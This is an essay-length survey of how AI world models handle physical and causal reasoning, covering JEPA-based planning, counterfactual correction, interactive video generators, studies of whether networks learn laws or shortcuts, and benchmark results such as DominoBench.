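Simulators also make mistakes with simple objects. A compact disc dropped onto another from a metre up lands at about 4.5 metres per second. A simulator with time steps longer than a third of a millisecond can miss the collision and let one disc pass through the other. When Boeing and Bräunl tested seven physics engines in 2007, all seven wrongly predicted that three balls dropped exactly one above another would form a stack.

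Davis and Marcus accept that simulation works well for prediction when the information is complete and the theory is good. Their objections therefore apply much less to using simulation as one part of physical reasoning than to treating it as the whole.

Programmers write most physics engines by hand, but a network can also learn to predict motion from examples. In *On the Learning Mechanisms in Physical Reasoning*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2022) tested whether such learned prediction helps a system solve the on-screen puzzles in PHYRE. The player places a red ball to make, for example, a green object touch a blue one. PHYRE has 25 puzzle types with 100 versions each, and a system scores higher when it needs fewer attempts.

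| What the system uses | New versions of familiar puzzles | Unfamiliar types of puzzle |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Motion predicted by a trained network | 85.5 | 50.9 |
| The opening picture only | 84.2 | 56.3 |
| The true motion, from the simulator | 96.6 | 94.2 |

A network that only classified the opening picture did about as well as the best learned simulator on familiar puzzles, and better on unfamiliar ones. When a network was given the true motion, unfamiliar puzzles became almost as easy as familiar ones, as we would expect from a general mechanism. But this last result overstates the benefit of simulation. The network saw eight snapshots of the motion, taken a second apart. In many puzzles these may have shown whether the red ball solved the puzzle, in which case the network only had to recognise success.

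When Li and colleagues replaced the true motion with a network's predictions, the advantage disappeared because the prediction errors accumulated. So an inaccurate simulation may be no better than a good guess from the first image.

For rigid blocks, simulation is close to a general solution, because a few rules cover every arrangement. Simulating a kitchen would require separate models of dough, steam, string and many other things, and building those models would be most of the work.

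### Predicting abstract representations

A video of someone carrying coffee through a garden may show thousands of moving leaves. A model that predicts pixels has to guess where each leaf will go, although the leaves don't affect the coffee. AMI Labs, which LeCun chairs, says much real-world sensor data is unpredictable in this way and that generative methods handle it poorly.

LeCun's alternative is the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. A network called the encoder turns the current frame into a list of numbers, z_t, which serves as a summary of the scene. A second network, the predictor F, takes this summary and the next action a_t and predicts the summary of the next frame. The encoder then processes the real next frame, and training adjusts both networks to reduce the squared distance between prediction and result:

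‖F(z_t, a_t) − z_{t+1}‖²

The summary can leave out the leaves because the objective doesn't require the model to redraw them. But the encoder can also satisfy the objective perfectly by giving every frame the same summary. The predictor is then always right, but the system has learned nothing. To prevent this collapse, *H-JEPA* (Zhang, Terver and colleagues, 2026) adds a term that pushes the summaries to spread out in a bell-shaped distribution.

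They also found a less obvious failure when they trained on DROID, a collection of recordings of remote-controlled robots. The room, lighting and objects change from one recording to the next but hardly at all within a recording. The encoder could therefore do well by summarising the room and ignoring the robot arm, and plans based on its summaries were useless. The researchers fixed this by also requiring that a network be able to infer from two consecutive summaries which action came between them. The basic objective rewards whatever is predictable, so on some data it needs an extra requirement to make the encoder keep the information that matters for acting.

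In *Intuitive physics understanding emerges from self-supervised pretraining on natural videos* (2025), Garrido and colleagues tested whether a JEPA learns everyday physics from video alone. They used V-JEPA, a model trained to predict summaries of the hidden parts of videos. They gave it a violation-of-expectation test like those used with infants, measuring surprise as the distance between the predicted summary and the actual one. This distance was usually larger for impossible events, such as an object vanishing behind a screen, than for possible ones. Models that predict pixels and language models that accept video scored closer to chance. Even versions of V-JEPA trained on only a week of unique footage scored above chance.

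V-JEPA can detect impossible events even though nobody built a concept of objects into it, which is evidence that a system doesn't have to start with Spelke's core knowledge. However, detecting an impossible event is easier than predicting what an action would change, and the causal hierarchy theorem shows that passive video may not contain enough information to predict that.

V-JEPA 2 therefore has a version that also learns from actions. According to JEPA Wiki's *World Models and Planning*, an unofficial reference page, this version was trained on 62 hours of DROID recordings after learning from web video. To plan, the system encodes a picture of the goal, tries many sequences of actions in the predictor, and picks one whose predicted summary is closest to the goal's. *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) reports that this takes about 16 seconds per action, compared with about 4 minutes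 for a planner that generates pixels.

The researchers then ran the model on robot arms in two laboratories without further training. It picked up and placed a cup 80% of the time in both. With a box, it succeeded 80% of the time in one laboratory and 50% in the other. The round percentages suggest few trials, so the difference may be partly luck. The difference would also fit Patel's point that a model that works in one place may need retraining for the next.

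### Planning at several timescales

A plan to cross a building involves hundreds of small movements. Errors in early predictions carry over into later ones, and the number of possible plans grows exponentially with their length. Masip, Swinnen and colleagues (2026), in *FF-JEPA*, say that the usual JEPA planning methods require too much computation and are ineffective for plans this long. They add that these methods typically need a picture of the goal. A picture can show a cup on a desk, but it can't show that the robot should avoid spilling on the way.

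AMI Labs addresses the first problem with H-JEPA, a stack of JEPAs that predict over different lengths of time. French Tech Journal's *AMI + JEPA* (2026) dates H-JEPA's release to 5 October 2026. In the main simulated tests, each level predicts twice as far ahead as the one below, so one step at level 3 covers four steps at level 1. Planning starts at the top level, where the system looks for a few coarse steps that lead towards the goal. The predicted result of the first coarse step becomes the target for the level below, and level 1 finally produces the commands that move the robot.

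The company's best-known result comes from Visual AntMaze, in which a simulated four-legged robot must find its way through a maze. Zhang and colleagues report that success rose from 18% with one level to 39% with two and 73% with three, then fell to 63% with four. The widely reported jump from 18% to 73% is therefore accurate, but it comes from one kind of simulated maze, with 50 test tasks and three training runs.

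Part of the gain comes from measuring progress better. In level 1's summaries, nearly every distant place seems equally far from the goal, while at higher levels the distance shrinks steadily along the corridors. To test how much this matters, the researchers planned with level 1 alone but measured distance using a higher level's summaries. This scored 31% with the two-level model, close to the 39% it reaches with full planning, but only about 22% with the three-level model, far below its full 73%. At three levels, then, the system also needs to break the route into shorter stages. A similar planner that broke up the route but used the same kind of summary at every level scored a little over half as high as H-JEPA.

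The higher levels improve on level 1 by leaving out detail. In the maze, they keep the robot's position and lose most of the detail about its legs, which move much faster than its body and are hard to predict far ahead. This happened only where some parts of the scene changed much faster than others, and hardly at all in the tasks of pushing or picking up objects. Fast details can matter, too. Coffee sloshes much faster than the person carrying it walks, so a high-level plan that ignores the sloshing might include a turn that the lower levels can't make without a spill.

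H-JEPA did badly with three or more levels on Push-T, where a simulated robot pushes a T-shaped block. Zhang and colleagues suspect a shortage of data, because the recordings are short and a four-level model can use only 14% as many examples as a single-level one. *WARP-JEPA* (2026) tried other planners on hierarchical JEPAs and found the same decline. With its best planner, success on Push-T fell from 63% with two levels to 18% with three and less than 1% with four, so better planning alone doesn't seem to fix the problem.

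French Tech Journal wrote that the maze result, if it holds up, would make long-range planning a problem of design rather than data. But if Zhang and colleagues are right about the cause, the Push-T results suggest that the design still depends heavily on suitable data. They also haven't yet shown that H-JEPA can control a physical robot. With the DROID recordings, they checked only how closely the planned arm movements followed the human operator's.

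The researchers used one training method, H-JEPA, to train separate models for the maze, the block and the other tasks. This is generality in Sutton's sense, in which the learning method is general but what it learns may not be. *RoboJEPA* (2026) comes closer to a single model because it learns from many types of robot at once. The paper reports that predictions improve along a regular curve as the model and its training data grow, and that planning improves along with the predictions. According to French Tech Journal, the largest version has 8 billion parameters. If the curve continues, a fairly general mechanism could improve gradually, as weather forecasting has.

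### Correcting a prediction afterwards

The predictions so far concern what will happen, so they don't tell us whether this morning's coffee would have stayed in the cup with a lid on. Developers of driving world models often claim that their systems answer such questions, but *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (2026) points out that these models use only what happened before the action. If a driver braked and the car skidded on ice, the model can generate a future in which the driver steered instead, but without using what the skid revealed about the road.

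Balestriero, Varaku and LeCun (2026), in *Counterfactual World Models*, propose a simple correction. Their main example is a boat in a current that nobody can see. In the version that Balestriero gave for Head Topics' *Counterfactual World Models Enable Zero-Shot Physics Inference for Robots*, the boat steers left and ends up two metres further downstream than the model predicted. To estimate where it would have ended up by steering right, one takes the model's prediction for steering right and adds the same two metres. If μ(z, a) is the model's average prediction for action a, the estimate for a different action a′ is

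observed outcome + μ(z, a′) − μ(z, a)

This shortens the three-step procedure for counterfactuals. The two metres already reflect the effect of the current, so one can apply them to the other case without working out what the current was.

The correction assumes the current would have pushed the boat equally far whichever way it steered. Over a short step this is nearly true, because the boat would have been in almost the same place. Over a longer step, the two courses separate and the boat may meet different currents. Suppose the current runs at 1 metre per second where the boat starts, and its speed increases by 0.1 metres per second for every metre to the right and decreases by the same amount for every metre to the left. The boat moves sideways at 2 metres per second. The model has no information that the current is stronger on one side, so it applies the drift observed on the left course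 unchanged to the right course.

| Length of step | Drift observed after steering left | True drift after steering right | Error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 seconds | 9.9 cm | 10.1 cm | 0.2 cm |
| 1 second | 0.9 m | 1.1 m | 0.2 m |
| 5 seconds | 2.5 m | 7.5 m | 5 m |

A step ten times as long produces about ten times the drift but a hundred times the error. Balestriero and colleagues prove that this scaling holds generally when the action and the disturbance act as separate, smooth forces. Each force has an effect proportional to the duration h, while the effect of each on the other grows with h². They also prove that, without further information about the system, no method can do substantially better in the worst case.

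How short a step must be depends on the system, and some systems don't need short steps. In a simulated robot hand with a badly calibrated motor, the correction became more accurate over longer steps, because the joints settled at positions where the fault added only a fixed offset.

In four simulators, the correction raised the share of variation in the true outcomes that the model explained from 38–46% to 86–96%. A predictor that knew the simulator perfectly but didn't see the outcome explained only about half. In 35–69% of cases, the corrected model found an action that would have reached the goal, compared with 14–23% for a planner that had the perfect simulator but didn't know the outcome. Seeing what happened in a particular case can therefore help more than having a better model of what usually happens.

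The correction fails when the disturbance changes what the action does. For example, a worn motor that delivers only a fraction of each command reduces large commands by more than small ones. In the robot hand, a fault of this kind made the corrected predictions worse than the uncorrected ones. The device that sometimes reversed the link between our cart and box would make the correction fail for the same reason.

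Contact is also a problem, because if the robot hit the block, the error from that attempt is little help in predicting what would have happened had it missed. The method also needs a compact description, such as the boat's position. On raw pixels, it leaves a dark mark and a blurred copy of the boat instead of moving it.

Within its range, this small causal rule could replace many special cases, since it needs no extra training and applies to boats, underwater vehicles and robot arms. But it doesn't cover making and breaking contact, which is largely what handling a cup involves, so it leaves out much of what a kitchen robot does. All of the tests were simulations with randomly chosen actions. Given recordings of a skipper who felt the current and steered against it, the model could misjudge the effect of steering, just as the observer in the coffee example misjudged the effect of lids.

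### Generating interactive video

Google DeepMind's Genie models predict pixels. A user describes a scene in words, then moves through it with a keyboard while the model generates each new frame from the earlier ones and the user's inputs. The Tech Portal's *Google newly released Genie 3 can create virtual environments from text prompts* (2025) reports that Genie 3 produced 24 frames per second and let users change the scene as they went, for example by adding rain. DeepMind used Genie 3 to train an agent called SIMA to find objects in virtual warehouses.

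Genie 4, which followed on 27 October 2026, adds sound and speaking characters. The Indian Express' *What is Genie 4, Google's new world model that can simulate humans* reports DeepMind's claim that the model accurately simulates aerodynamics and collisions. A convincing demonstration is weak evidence for that claim, because viewers notice when a ball passes through a wall, but few would notice if it bounced 20% too high. Controlled experiments are needed to test whether video models learn physical laws at all.

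The main criticism of such models is that they draw what a scene looks like without keeping track of what is in it. According to *世界模型* ("World models", 2026) in 科技日报 (Science and Technology Daily), Fei-Fei Li and her company World Labs make a related distinction between renderers, which output pixels, simulators, which output shapes and physical states, and planners, which output actions. Genie is a renderer under this scheme because it outputs pixels.

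Simulators and renderers differ in how they handle objects that go out of sight. If a user puts a mug in a cupboard, explores the garden and comes back, a simulator still has the mug there because it keeps a record of the mug's position. A renderer has to reconstruct the inside of the cupboard from earlier frames, and may produce a different mug or none. The Czech site SMARTmania reports in *Genie 4* that DeepMind admits details and object permanence can drift in Genie 4, especially in long simulations, after several complicated edits, or when the user moves around.

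A defender could answer that drawing the same room correctly from every side requires representing the room somehow. Genie would then have an implicit model of the scene, in Oh's sense, which could become more reliable with each version. That is plausible, but the published durations don't yet show a clear trend. Genie 2 worlds lasted 10 to 20 seconds. Google said that Genie 3 stayed consistent for "a few minutes", but The Indian Express reports that Genie 4 lasts up to two minutes and that this is double its predecessor's limit.

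Genie's users can also ask for events unlike anything in its training videos. *World Models* warns that when an action is very different from those in the data, a model may generate a future that looks coherent but is causally wrong, which the survey calls a counterfactual hallucination. This is especially dangerous when training a robot inside a generated world, because the robot could learn to rely on effects that don't exist.

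Genie 4 isn't a single mechanism either. ETV Bharat's *Google Launches Genie 4* (2026) explains that one Gemini model grounds the simulation's look and behaviour in reality, while another watches the scene, breaks tasks into steps and checks whether each step has happened. DeepMind therefore relies on a language model to help keep events coherent. This may work very well, but it makes the system's grasp of a scene depend partly on Gemini's physical and causal understanding, including its gaps.

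Fysiverse, a system from the Fudan University professor Zhang Lihua and his team, combines the approaches differently. According to 科技日报, it first uses a physics engine to compute what will happen, then a generative model to show what it will look like. The mug would stay in the cupboard because the engine keeps a record of it. But the engine would need a suitable model for every material in the scene, so Davis and Marcus's question about scissors and firewood would still apply.

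## What trained networks learn: cases, shortcuts or laws

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that an apple may fall in a generated video only because the user's prompt asked for it. To find out what a model has learned, some researchers train or adapt models on data they have chosen, then test them on situations they deliberately left out.

A network can predict data from a physical system well in several ways. It may copy the most similar case it has seen. It may use heuristics, which are shortcuts that give right answers in some range of cases without representing why. Or it may have learned the physical law. All three can give the same predictions within the range of the training data. Suppose a network has watched balls roll at between 1 and 4 metres per second, and we show it one rolling at 6. If it copies, it will probably predict that the ball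 slows to about 4, whereas if it has learned that a freely moving ball keeps its speed, it will predict that the ball continues at 6.

### Balls that drift back to familiar speeds

In *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) trained video-predicting models on simulated scenes of three kinds: a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding without losing energy, and a ball thrown sideways and falling. The training sets contained 30,000, 300,000 or 3 million videos. Each model saw three frames, enough to work out how fast the balls were moving, and generated the rest. The researchers then measured the balls' speeds in the generated frames.

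With the ball at constant speed, a large model trained on 3 million videos was nearly perfect within the trained range. Its average error was 0.012, while the measuring method alone produces an error of 0.010. When the ball's speed or size was outside the range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times as large. More data didn't reliably reduce the error outside the range. A medium-sized model's error there was 0.433 with 30,000 videos, 0.328 with 300,000 and 0.358 with 3 million.

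The models did better when the missing cases lay between familiar ones. Kang and colleagues trained a model only on slow balls (speeds of 1 to 1.25) and fast balls (3.75 to 4), then tested it on speeds in between. With this wide gap, the model tended to speed the balls up or slow them down until they moved like the balls in its training videos. When the researchers narrowed the gap, it handled most of the missing speeds correctly.

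Other tests suggest that the models were matching stored cases. One model was trained on fast balls moving in both directions. When it continued a video of a slow ball moving right, the ball sometimes turned round and went left, which never happened with a model trained only on rightward motion. Another model was trained on red balls and blue squares. In all 1,400 tests of this kind, it turned red squares into balls and blue balls into squares, and the red squares changed as soon as it began generating frames. By comparing pairs of properties in this way, the researchers found that the models matched cases by colour first, then by size, speed and shape.

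The red square is a slightly unfair test. Every red object in the training videos was a ball, so the videos supported "red things are round" and "objects keep their shape" equally well. A person would choose the second rule from a lifetime of watching objects, but the part of the model that predicts motion was trained only on the simulator's videos. The errors in speed are harder to excuse, because the law the model missed is one of the simplest.

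### A lamp in an earthquake

Models with broader training do better. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six existing models that turn a picture into a video and adapted them using 5,206 simulated videos of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. Each model received a picture of the lamp at rest and a record of the ceiling's movements, and generated twelve seconds of video. The researchers trained the models only to match the simulated videos, without giving them any physical laws.

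Before this training, none of the six models could produce a normal swing in any of 60 tests. Afterwards, the researchers tested them on 400 cases with new earthquakes, buildings, rod lengths or hanging objects. The best model, Wan, had an average horizontal error of 19 millimetres, less than one pixel. When the researchers halved, switched or stopped the shaking halfway through, Wan changed the lamp's motion accurately in 60 of 63 cases, which it could hardly have done by replaying training videos.

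A small error doesn't show which laws the motion follows, so the researchers tested for three of them separately. Some of these laws barely affected the training videos because most of the swings were small.

| What the lamp should do | Size of the effect in the training videos, relative to the swing | Models that reproduced it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Swing most when the shaking matches its natural rhythm | This is the main swing | 6 of 6 |
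| Rise at both ends of the swing, because the rod keeps it on a circle | 5.8% | 5 of 6 |
| Take longer over wide swings | 0.74% | 5 of 6 after seeing two seconds of motion, 1 of 6 from a single picture |

(The percentages compare squared displacements.)

The last effect is small. For a swing of θ radians to each side, the time per swing is roughly 1 + θ²/16 times the time for a tiny swing, so a lamp released at 60° takes about 7% longer than one released at 10°. Given two seconds of a real swing, five models reproduced most or all of this difference. To check that the models weren't copying the rhythm of those two seconds, the researchers substituted an artificial swing whose timing did not depend on its width, and most of the effect remained.

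Most of the models failed without the two seconds of motion. Given only a picture of the lamp held out at a wide angle, Wan reproduced the effect in three of four sets of runs. The other models shrank the swing or got its timing wrong, and two of them left the lamp motionless in mid-air in all 40 releases from 60°. Li and colleagues explain that predicting motion requires a starting state as well as a law, and that a single picture doesn't show whether the lamp is moving. A model that has learned the right law can therefore still produce a wrong video, which matters when diagnosing a robot's errors.

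The results also seem to conflict with those of Kang and colleagues. The rods in the training videos were between 0.81 and 1.51 metres long. A model that copied the nearest case would swing a lamp on a 1.76-metre rod as if the rod were 1.51 metres long. Four of the six models didn't do this. For rods outside the trained range, the lengths implied by Wan's timing were typically within 6.3% of the true lengths, while the nearest trained lengths were 14–17% off.

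Earlier training seems to explain much of the difference. Li and colleagues trained two more models on the lamp videos alone. Their error on 120 test cases was about half of Wan's, and they too learned the effect of wide swings if they were first shown some motion. But their timing went beyond the trained range in only 14 to 18 of 36 tests, compared with all 36 for Wan. When shown three objects hanging side by side, they merged them into one object in the middle, where the lamp had always been.

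The training footage for the six existing models probably included thousands of swinging objects, on rods, ropes and chains of every length. Cases outside the range of the lamp videos may therefore have been well inside the range of that footage. The experiment is good evidence that broad training helps a model cope with new cases, as Alexander would expect, but weaker evidence that the model no longer relies on case-matching.

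Collisions remained difficult. The researchers trained one version of Wan on several systems, including a block that rocks on a shaking floor and should lose speed each time it lands. In the generated videos, it lost only 31% as much speed as it should have. Li and colleagues suggest this may be because an impact is brief, whereas the effect of wide swings acts throughout the motion. Balestriero and colleagues' correction for counterfactuals also works poorly with contact.

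### Planets without gravity

A network can also predict motion almost perfectly without using the law that explains it. Johannes Kepler predicted the planets' motion this way in the seventeenth century, after finding that they move in ellipses. Isaac Newton's law of gravity later explained the ellipses, and it also applied to many things besides planets. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether a network that had learned to predict orbits would also learn Newton's law.

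The researchers trained a transformer, the kind of network used in language models, on 10 million simulated solar systems. On new solar systems, its predictions of each planet's next position accounted for more than 99.99% of the variation in position. They then gave it a little information about a related quantity and tested how it filled in the rest. If the network had already been computing gravitational forces, it should need only a few examples to learn to output them.

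It didn't do this. Vafa and colleagues trained it further on 1% of the true forces in our own solar system, and its predictions for the remainder were poor. They then trained it on forces from 10,000 solar systems and used a program to search for a formula that fitted its answers. The true law is

F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. For one sample of solar systems, the program found F ∝ cos(cos(2.19m₁)), which leaves out both the distance and the second mass. Four other samples gave four other formulas, none of them close to Newton's. When the researchers gave a model the true masses, positions and velocities, the same procedure recovered the right law every time.

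This comparison may have favoured the model with the true masses. The force on a light planet depends on its mass, but its orbit hardly does, so the transformer had little chance to learn the masses from its data. But that can't explain why three of the five formulas leave out distance.

A more serious objection is that the network could predict the orbits without learning Newton's law. The simulation left out the planets' pull on one another, so ellipses were enough to predict every orbit, and training rewarded correct positions regardless of how the network computed them. The result therefore shows that near-perfect prediction is poor evidence that a network has learned Newton's law, but not that transformers are unable to learn it.

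### Legal moves without a map

The same problem occurs in tasks without physics. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), an earlier study by Vafa and others, is the source of the language model that lost its way in Manhattan when researchers blocked 1% of the streets. One test in the study relies on the fact that a driver has the same options at a corner whichever route led there. A network trained on random routes passed this test 100% of the time when the researchers considered only the next turn, but 50% of the time when they considered longer continuations. It had learned which turns were legal without reliably keeping track of where it was. This fits Richens and colleagues' proof that an agent needs no model of the world to pursue goals only one step away.

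Marcus accepts that a network trained on Othello seems to keep track of the board. Vafa and colleagues (2025) trained five kinds of network on Othello games, and each network's preferred move was legal at least about 90% of the time. The researchers then trained networks on new tasks that depend on the board, such as saying which player has more pieces, and found that the networks made little use of the board. When asked to reconstruct it, a network often got some squares wrong but produced a board with exactly the same legal moves as the real one. It had apparently kept the information it needed to choose a legal move and lost some of the rest.

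### Subtraction by many small hints

The studies so far judged networks mostly by their answers. Small calculations are simple enough that researchers can also examine how a network produces its answer. Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024), in *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, studied how four language models, including two versions of Llama 3, complete problems such as "226 − 68 =" without writing out any working. To find out which parts of a model mattered, they replaced one part's activity with its activity during a different calculation and measured how much the answer changed.

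About 200 neurons in each of the later layers, or 1.5% of the total, were enough to produce correct answers. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of these neurons to simple patterns. For example, one neuron became active when the result of a subtraction was between 150 and 180, and made all the answers in that range slightly more likely. Others became active when, for example, the first number was even. The researchers call the collection a "bag of heuristics".

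A network can combine rough hints into an exact answer. Suppose it is given a subtraction problem whose answer is 158. One neuron favours answers from 150 to 180, another favours answers ending in 8, and a third favours answers that leave a remainder of 2 when divided by 3. Only 158 fits all three, though none of these neurons subtracts or carries digits.

The hints do produce the answers. When the researchers switched off all the neurons for one pattern, accuracy on sums that fitted the pattern fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%, and accuracy on other sums fell less. They also examined saved copies of one model, Pythia-6.9B, from different stages of training. The hints accumulated gradually, and there was no sign that a different method had come before them or was replacing them.

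This is close to what Alexander describes, since many partial skills merged into an ability that works most of the time. It also has the weakness Marcus would predict, because a hint about results between 150 and 180 doesn't help when the result is 15,000. However, the models in this study read a number such as 226 as a single symbol. Nikankin and colleagues acknowledge that models that read one digit at a time, as people do in column arithmetic, might learn a different method.

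### When a network drops its memorised answers

Networks sometimes replace memorised cases with a rule. In *Grokking* (2022), Power, Burda and colleagues trained small networks on tables of simple mathematical operations, leaving out some entries as a test. In some experiments, a network learned its training examples perfectly while doing no better than chance on the test. After much more training on the same examples, its test score rose to perfect. The researchers called this delayed success grokking.

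The best-understood example is addition on a clock face with 113 hours, where 100 + 20 = 7 because the count starts again after 113. A network could memorise all 12,769 sums. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that their network had instead learned to turn addition into rotation. It represents each number a as an angle wa on a circle, where w is a whole-number multiple k of 2π/113. A standard identity then adds the angles:

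cos(wa)·cos(wb) − sin(wa)·sin(wb) = cos(w(a + b))

The network gives each possible answer c a score of cos(w(a + b − c)), which is highest when c is correct. With k = 1, the neighbouring answers score 99.8% as high, so they would be easy to confuse with the correct one. The network therefore adds up scores from several circles with different values of k, and only the correct answer scores highest on all of them. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reports that such networks use between three and eight values of k, and that different training settings can lead to different circuits for the same task.

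Once Nanda and colleagues knew the method, they could measure how much of it the network had learned at each stage. They found that the network first memorises its examples, then builds the rotation circuit alongside the memorised answers, and finally removes those answers. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) explains that one can test this circuit alone by disabling everything else. The circuit improves smoothly during training, but the test score stays low because, as *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) puts it, "noise" from the memorised answers interferes with the general method. The score rises sharply only when the network removes those answers.

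Someone who could measure the circuit would therefore have predicted the jump. But the researchers could measure it only after they worked out what it was. Nobody can make such a measurement for a general model of kitchens, because nobody knows what to look for.

Grokking depends on a conflict between fitting the training examples and keeping the network simple. In *Omnigrok* (2022), Liu, Michaud and Tegmark trace it to the size of a network's weights. Networks with large weights can fit the training examples perfectly, but only those with moderate weights also do well on new examples. A network that starts with large weights quickly memorises the training examples. Weight decay, a common training rule that keeps shrinking the weights, may then take a long time to bring them into the range where the network generalises.

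Liu, Michaud and Tegmark changed these conditions to produce grokking in tasks with images, language and molecules, and to eliminate it in arithmetic. Miller, O'Neill and Bui (2023), in *Grokking Beyond Neural Networks*, found it even in linear regression, one of the simplest statistical methods. So grokking isn't limited to exact tasks. However, researchers had to set up the conditions for it in the image, language and molecule tasks, and it can weaken as a task gets harder. *Fourier Circuits in Neural Networks and Transformers* (2024) reports that grokking became less pronounced as the number of inputs in clock addition rose from two to five.

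Large video and language models may not do the same. The classic experiments keep training on a small set of examples long after the network has memorised them, whereas large models are trained on most of their data only a few times. There may also be no compact rule for them to learn. Addition on a clock can be done as a rotation, but there is no reason to think that cutting, spilling and kneading all follow from a formula that short.

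### What makes a network learn a rule

Variety is the best-supported answer. Kang and colleagues also trained models on busier scenes, in which objects such as bars, jars and balls fall and collide. Each scene contained four of eight object types, giving 70 possible combinations. They varied how many combinations the training set included and asked people to judge whether the generated videos were physically plausible.

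| Combinations in training | Implausible videos with familiar combinations | Implausible videos with new combinations |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 | 3% | 67% |
| 30 | 3% | 18% |
| 60 | 2% | 10% |

The number of training videos also rose, from 600,000 to 6 million, so the table doesn't fully separate variety from quantity. But quantity probably wasn't the main problem, because the model trained on six combinations already did well on those six. A smaller model trained on 60 combinations produced implausible videos for new combinations 24% of the time, so model size also helped.

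Both sides can use these results. Failures on new combinations fell by 57 percentage points without any new method, which supports Alexander. But the six combinations included every possible pair of object types, so a model that had learned how each pair interacts would have needed little more. The model trained on those six still failed on two thirds of the new scenes. Even after training on 60 of the 70 combinations, the largest model failed five times as often on new combinations as on familiar ones, and a robot will never practise that large a share of the combinations in a kitchen.

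The kind of variety in the training data matters as well. The 2024 study of Manhattan routes also tested two Othello networks by replacing their chosen move with another legal one and making them continue. A network trained on computer-generated games continued almost perfectly, while one trained on championship games failed immediately. Champions rarely make bad moves, so their games seldom show what the board looks like after one. Robots that learn only from skilled demonstrators may have a similar gap, since experts seldom let a cup slip and so seldom show how to catch it.

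Pressure towards simplicity also helps, as grokking shows, but only if the rule is the simplest solution that works. The Othello networks seem to have simplified too far, because they lost details of the board that didn't affect the next legal move. Nothing in the orbit network's training favoured gravity over ellipses. In both cases, a more demanding training task might have made the missing information useful. For example, the orbit data could include planets that pull strongly on one another, so that ellipses no longer fit.

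Another option is to build in part of the answer. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) found a problem with how Vafa and colleagues' planetary network represented position. The network divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated them as unrelated symbols, so it had to learn from scratch that bin 3,000 is next to bin 3,001. It learned the layout only roughly, and without accurate distances it couldn't have computed gravity.

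Liu and colleagues gave their own network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Small errors then built up until the predicted planets fell into the sun or flew off to infinity, so they added random noise to the past positions during training. The network then predicted orbits well, but it still worked from the shape of the orbit, as Kepler did. When its input was the last 100 positions, they could read the size and shape of the ellipse almost perfectly from its internal activity, and the force less accurately. When they cut the input to the last two positions, they could read the force almost perfectly instead.

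This is less impressive than it sounds. For a short time step Δ, the next position is roughly

2 × current position − previous position + Δ² × acceleration

and acceleration is proportional to force. A network that predicts accurately from two positions therefore has to compute something very close to the force. The researchers made the law almost unavoidable by removing the alternatives. Moreover, the network that fitted ellipses made better predictions. Liu and colleagues argue that the one with the forces should cope better with situations unlike its training, but they present this as speculation.

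Less specific structure can help too. *World Models Need a Physical Registry* (2026) adds slots to a video model to hold a forecast of how the scene will develop. A JEPA supplies the first version of the forecast, and training then pushes the contents of the slots towards a summary of what happened. In a controlled comparison on Physics-IQ Verified, which checks generated videos against real recordings, the score rose from 41 with ordinary training to 51 with the slots. The test videos came from different camera positions from the training videos but presumably showed the same events, so this is a weak test of generality. When the researchers trained on other videos instead, the slots raised various models' scores by 1.5 to 6.3 points.

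Someone has to choose the built-in structure, and a choice that works for one problem can fail on another. Two positions are enough to predict a planet's motion because nothing about its orbit is hidden, but a household robot that could see only the last two frames would have no record of a mug in a cupboard as soon as someone closed the door.

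## How current models do on tests of physical and causal reasoning

Researchers can choose the training data for small networks they train themselves, but not for the largest commercial models. They therefore test the commercial models on benchmark questions and compare the scores with those expected from guessing and, ideally, with human scores. Several of the newest benchmarks have no human scores.

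### Impossible events

People are clearly better than current models at spotting impossible events. *IntPhys 2* (2025) describes a violation-of-expectation test that uses simulated videos. Each impossible event breaks one of four principles: objects continue to exist when out of sight, don't turn into something else, move along continuous paths, and don't pass through one another. People were almost always right, while most models scored about 50%, no better than guessing.

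This test is harder than the ones on which Garrido and colleagues found V-JEPA did well. According to *Learning Intuitive Physics May Require More than Visual Data* (2025), it adds moving shadows, changing light, objects that hide one another naturally, and moving cameras. None of these changes the physics, and people have little trouble with them. A model that spots a vanishing ball only in a plain, well-lit scene has learned a special case. These results date from August 2025, so newer models may do better.

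When infants notice that something is wrong, their surprise is often the first step towards adapting to a new physical environment, as *InPhyRe Discovers* (2025) points out. The paper tests whether models can work out unfamiliar physical laws from examples, and reports that they struggle to do so.

### Chain reactions

The newest test, *DominoBench* (Ferrara, 2026), covers events with several steps. Thirty models had to predict from still pictures who would die if someone pushed a ball. The pictures showed ramps, ledges, pendulums, seesaws and dominoes, with people standing or lying among them.

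The 854 pictures form 427 pairs. The pictures in each pair differ in a single measurement, by at most three quarters of a grid square, and this reverses the outcome for one person. In one pair, a ball drops into a bucket on a seesaw, and spikes on the seesaw hang over someone lying on the ground. If the counterweight is 1.25 squares wide, the ball outweighs it and the spikes come down, but if it is 1.5 squares wide, the seesaw doesn't move. Claude Opus 5.5 got both pictures wrong.

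A model that overlooks the difference gives the same answer twice, so it is right about that person half the time. If a model solves a share s of the pairs and gives the same answer twice for the rest, its accuracy is (1 + s)/2. Such a model scores 60% if it solves a fifth of the pairs and 75% if it solves half.

| Model | Right about the person whose fate changes | Everything right in both pictures | Right about that person when given the calculation |
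| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 75% | 40% | 81% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 75% | 39% | 80% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 59% | 13% | 88% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 61% | 16% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 60% | 16% | 85% |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 16 points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored no higher than Opus 4.1, which is about a year older. An average of the two companies' gains would show moderate progress and hide this difference.

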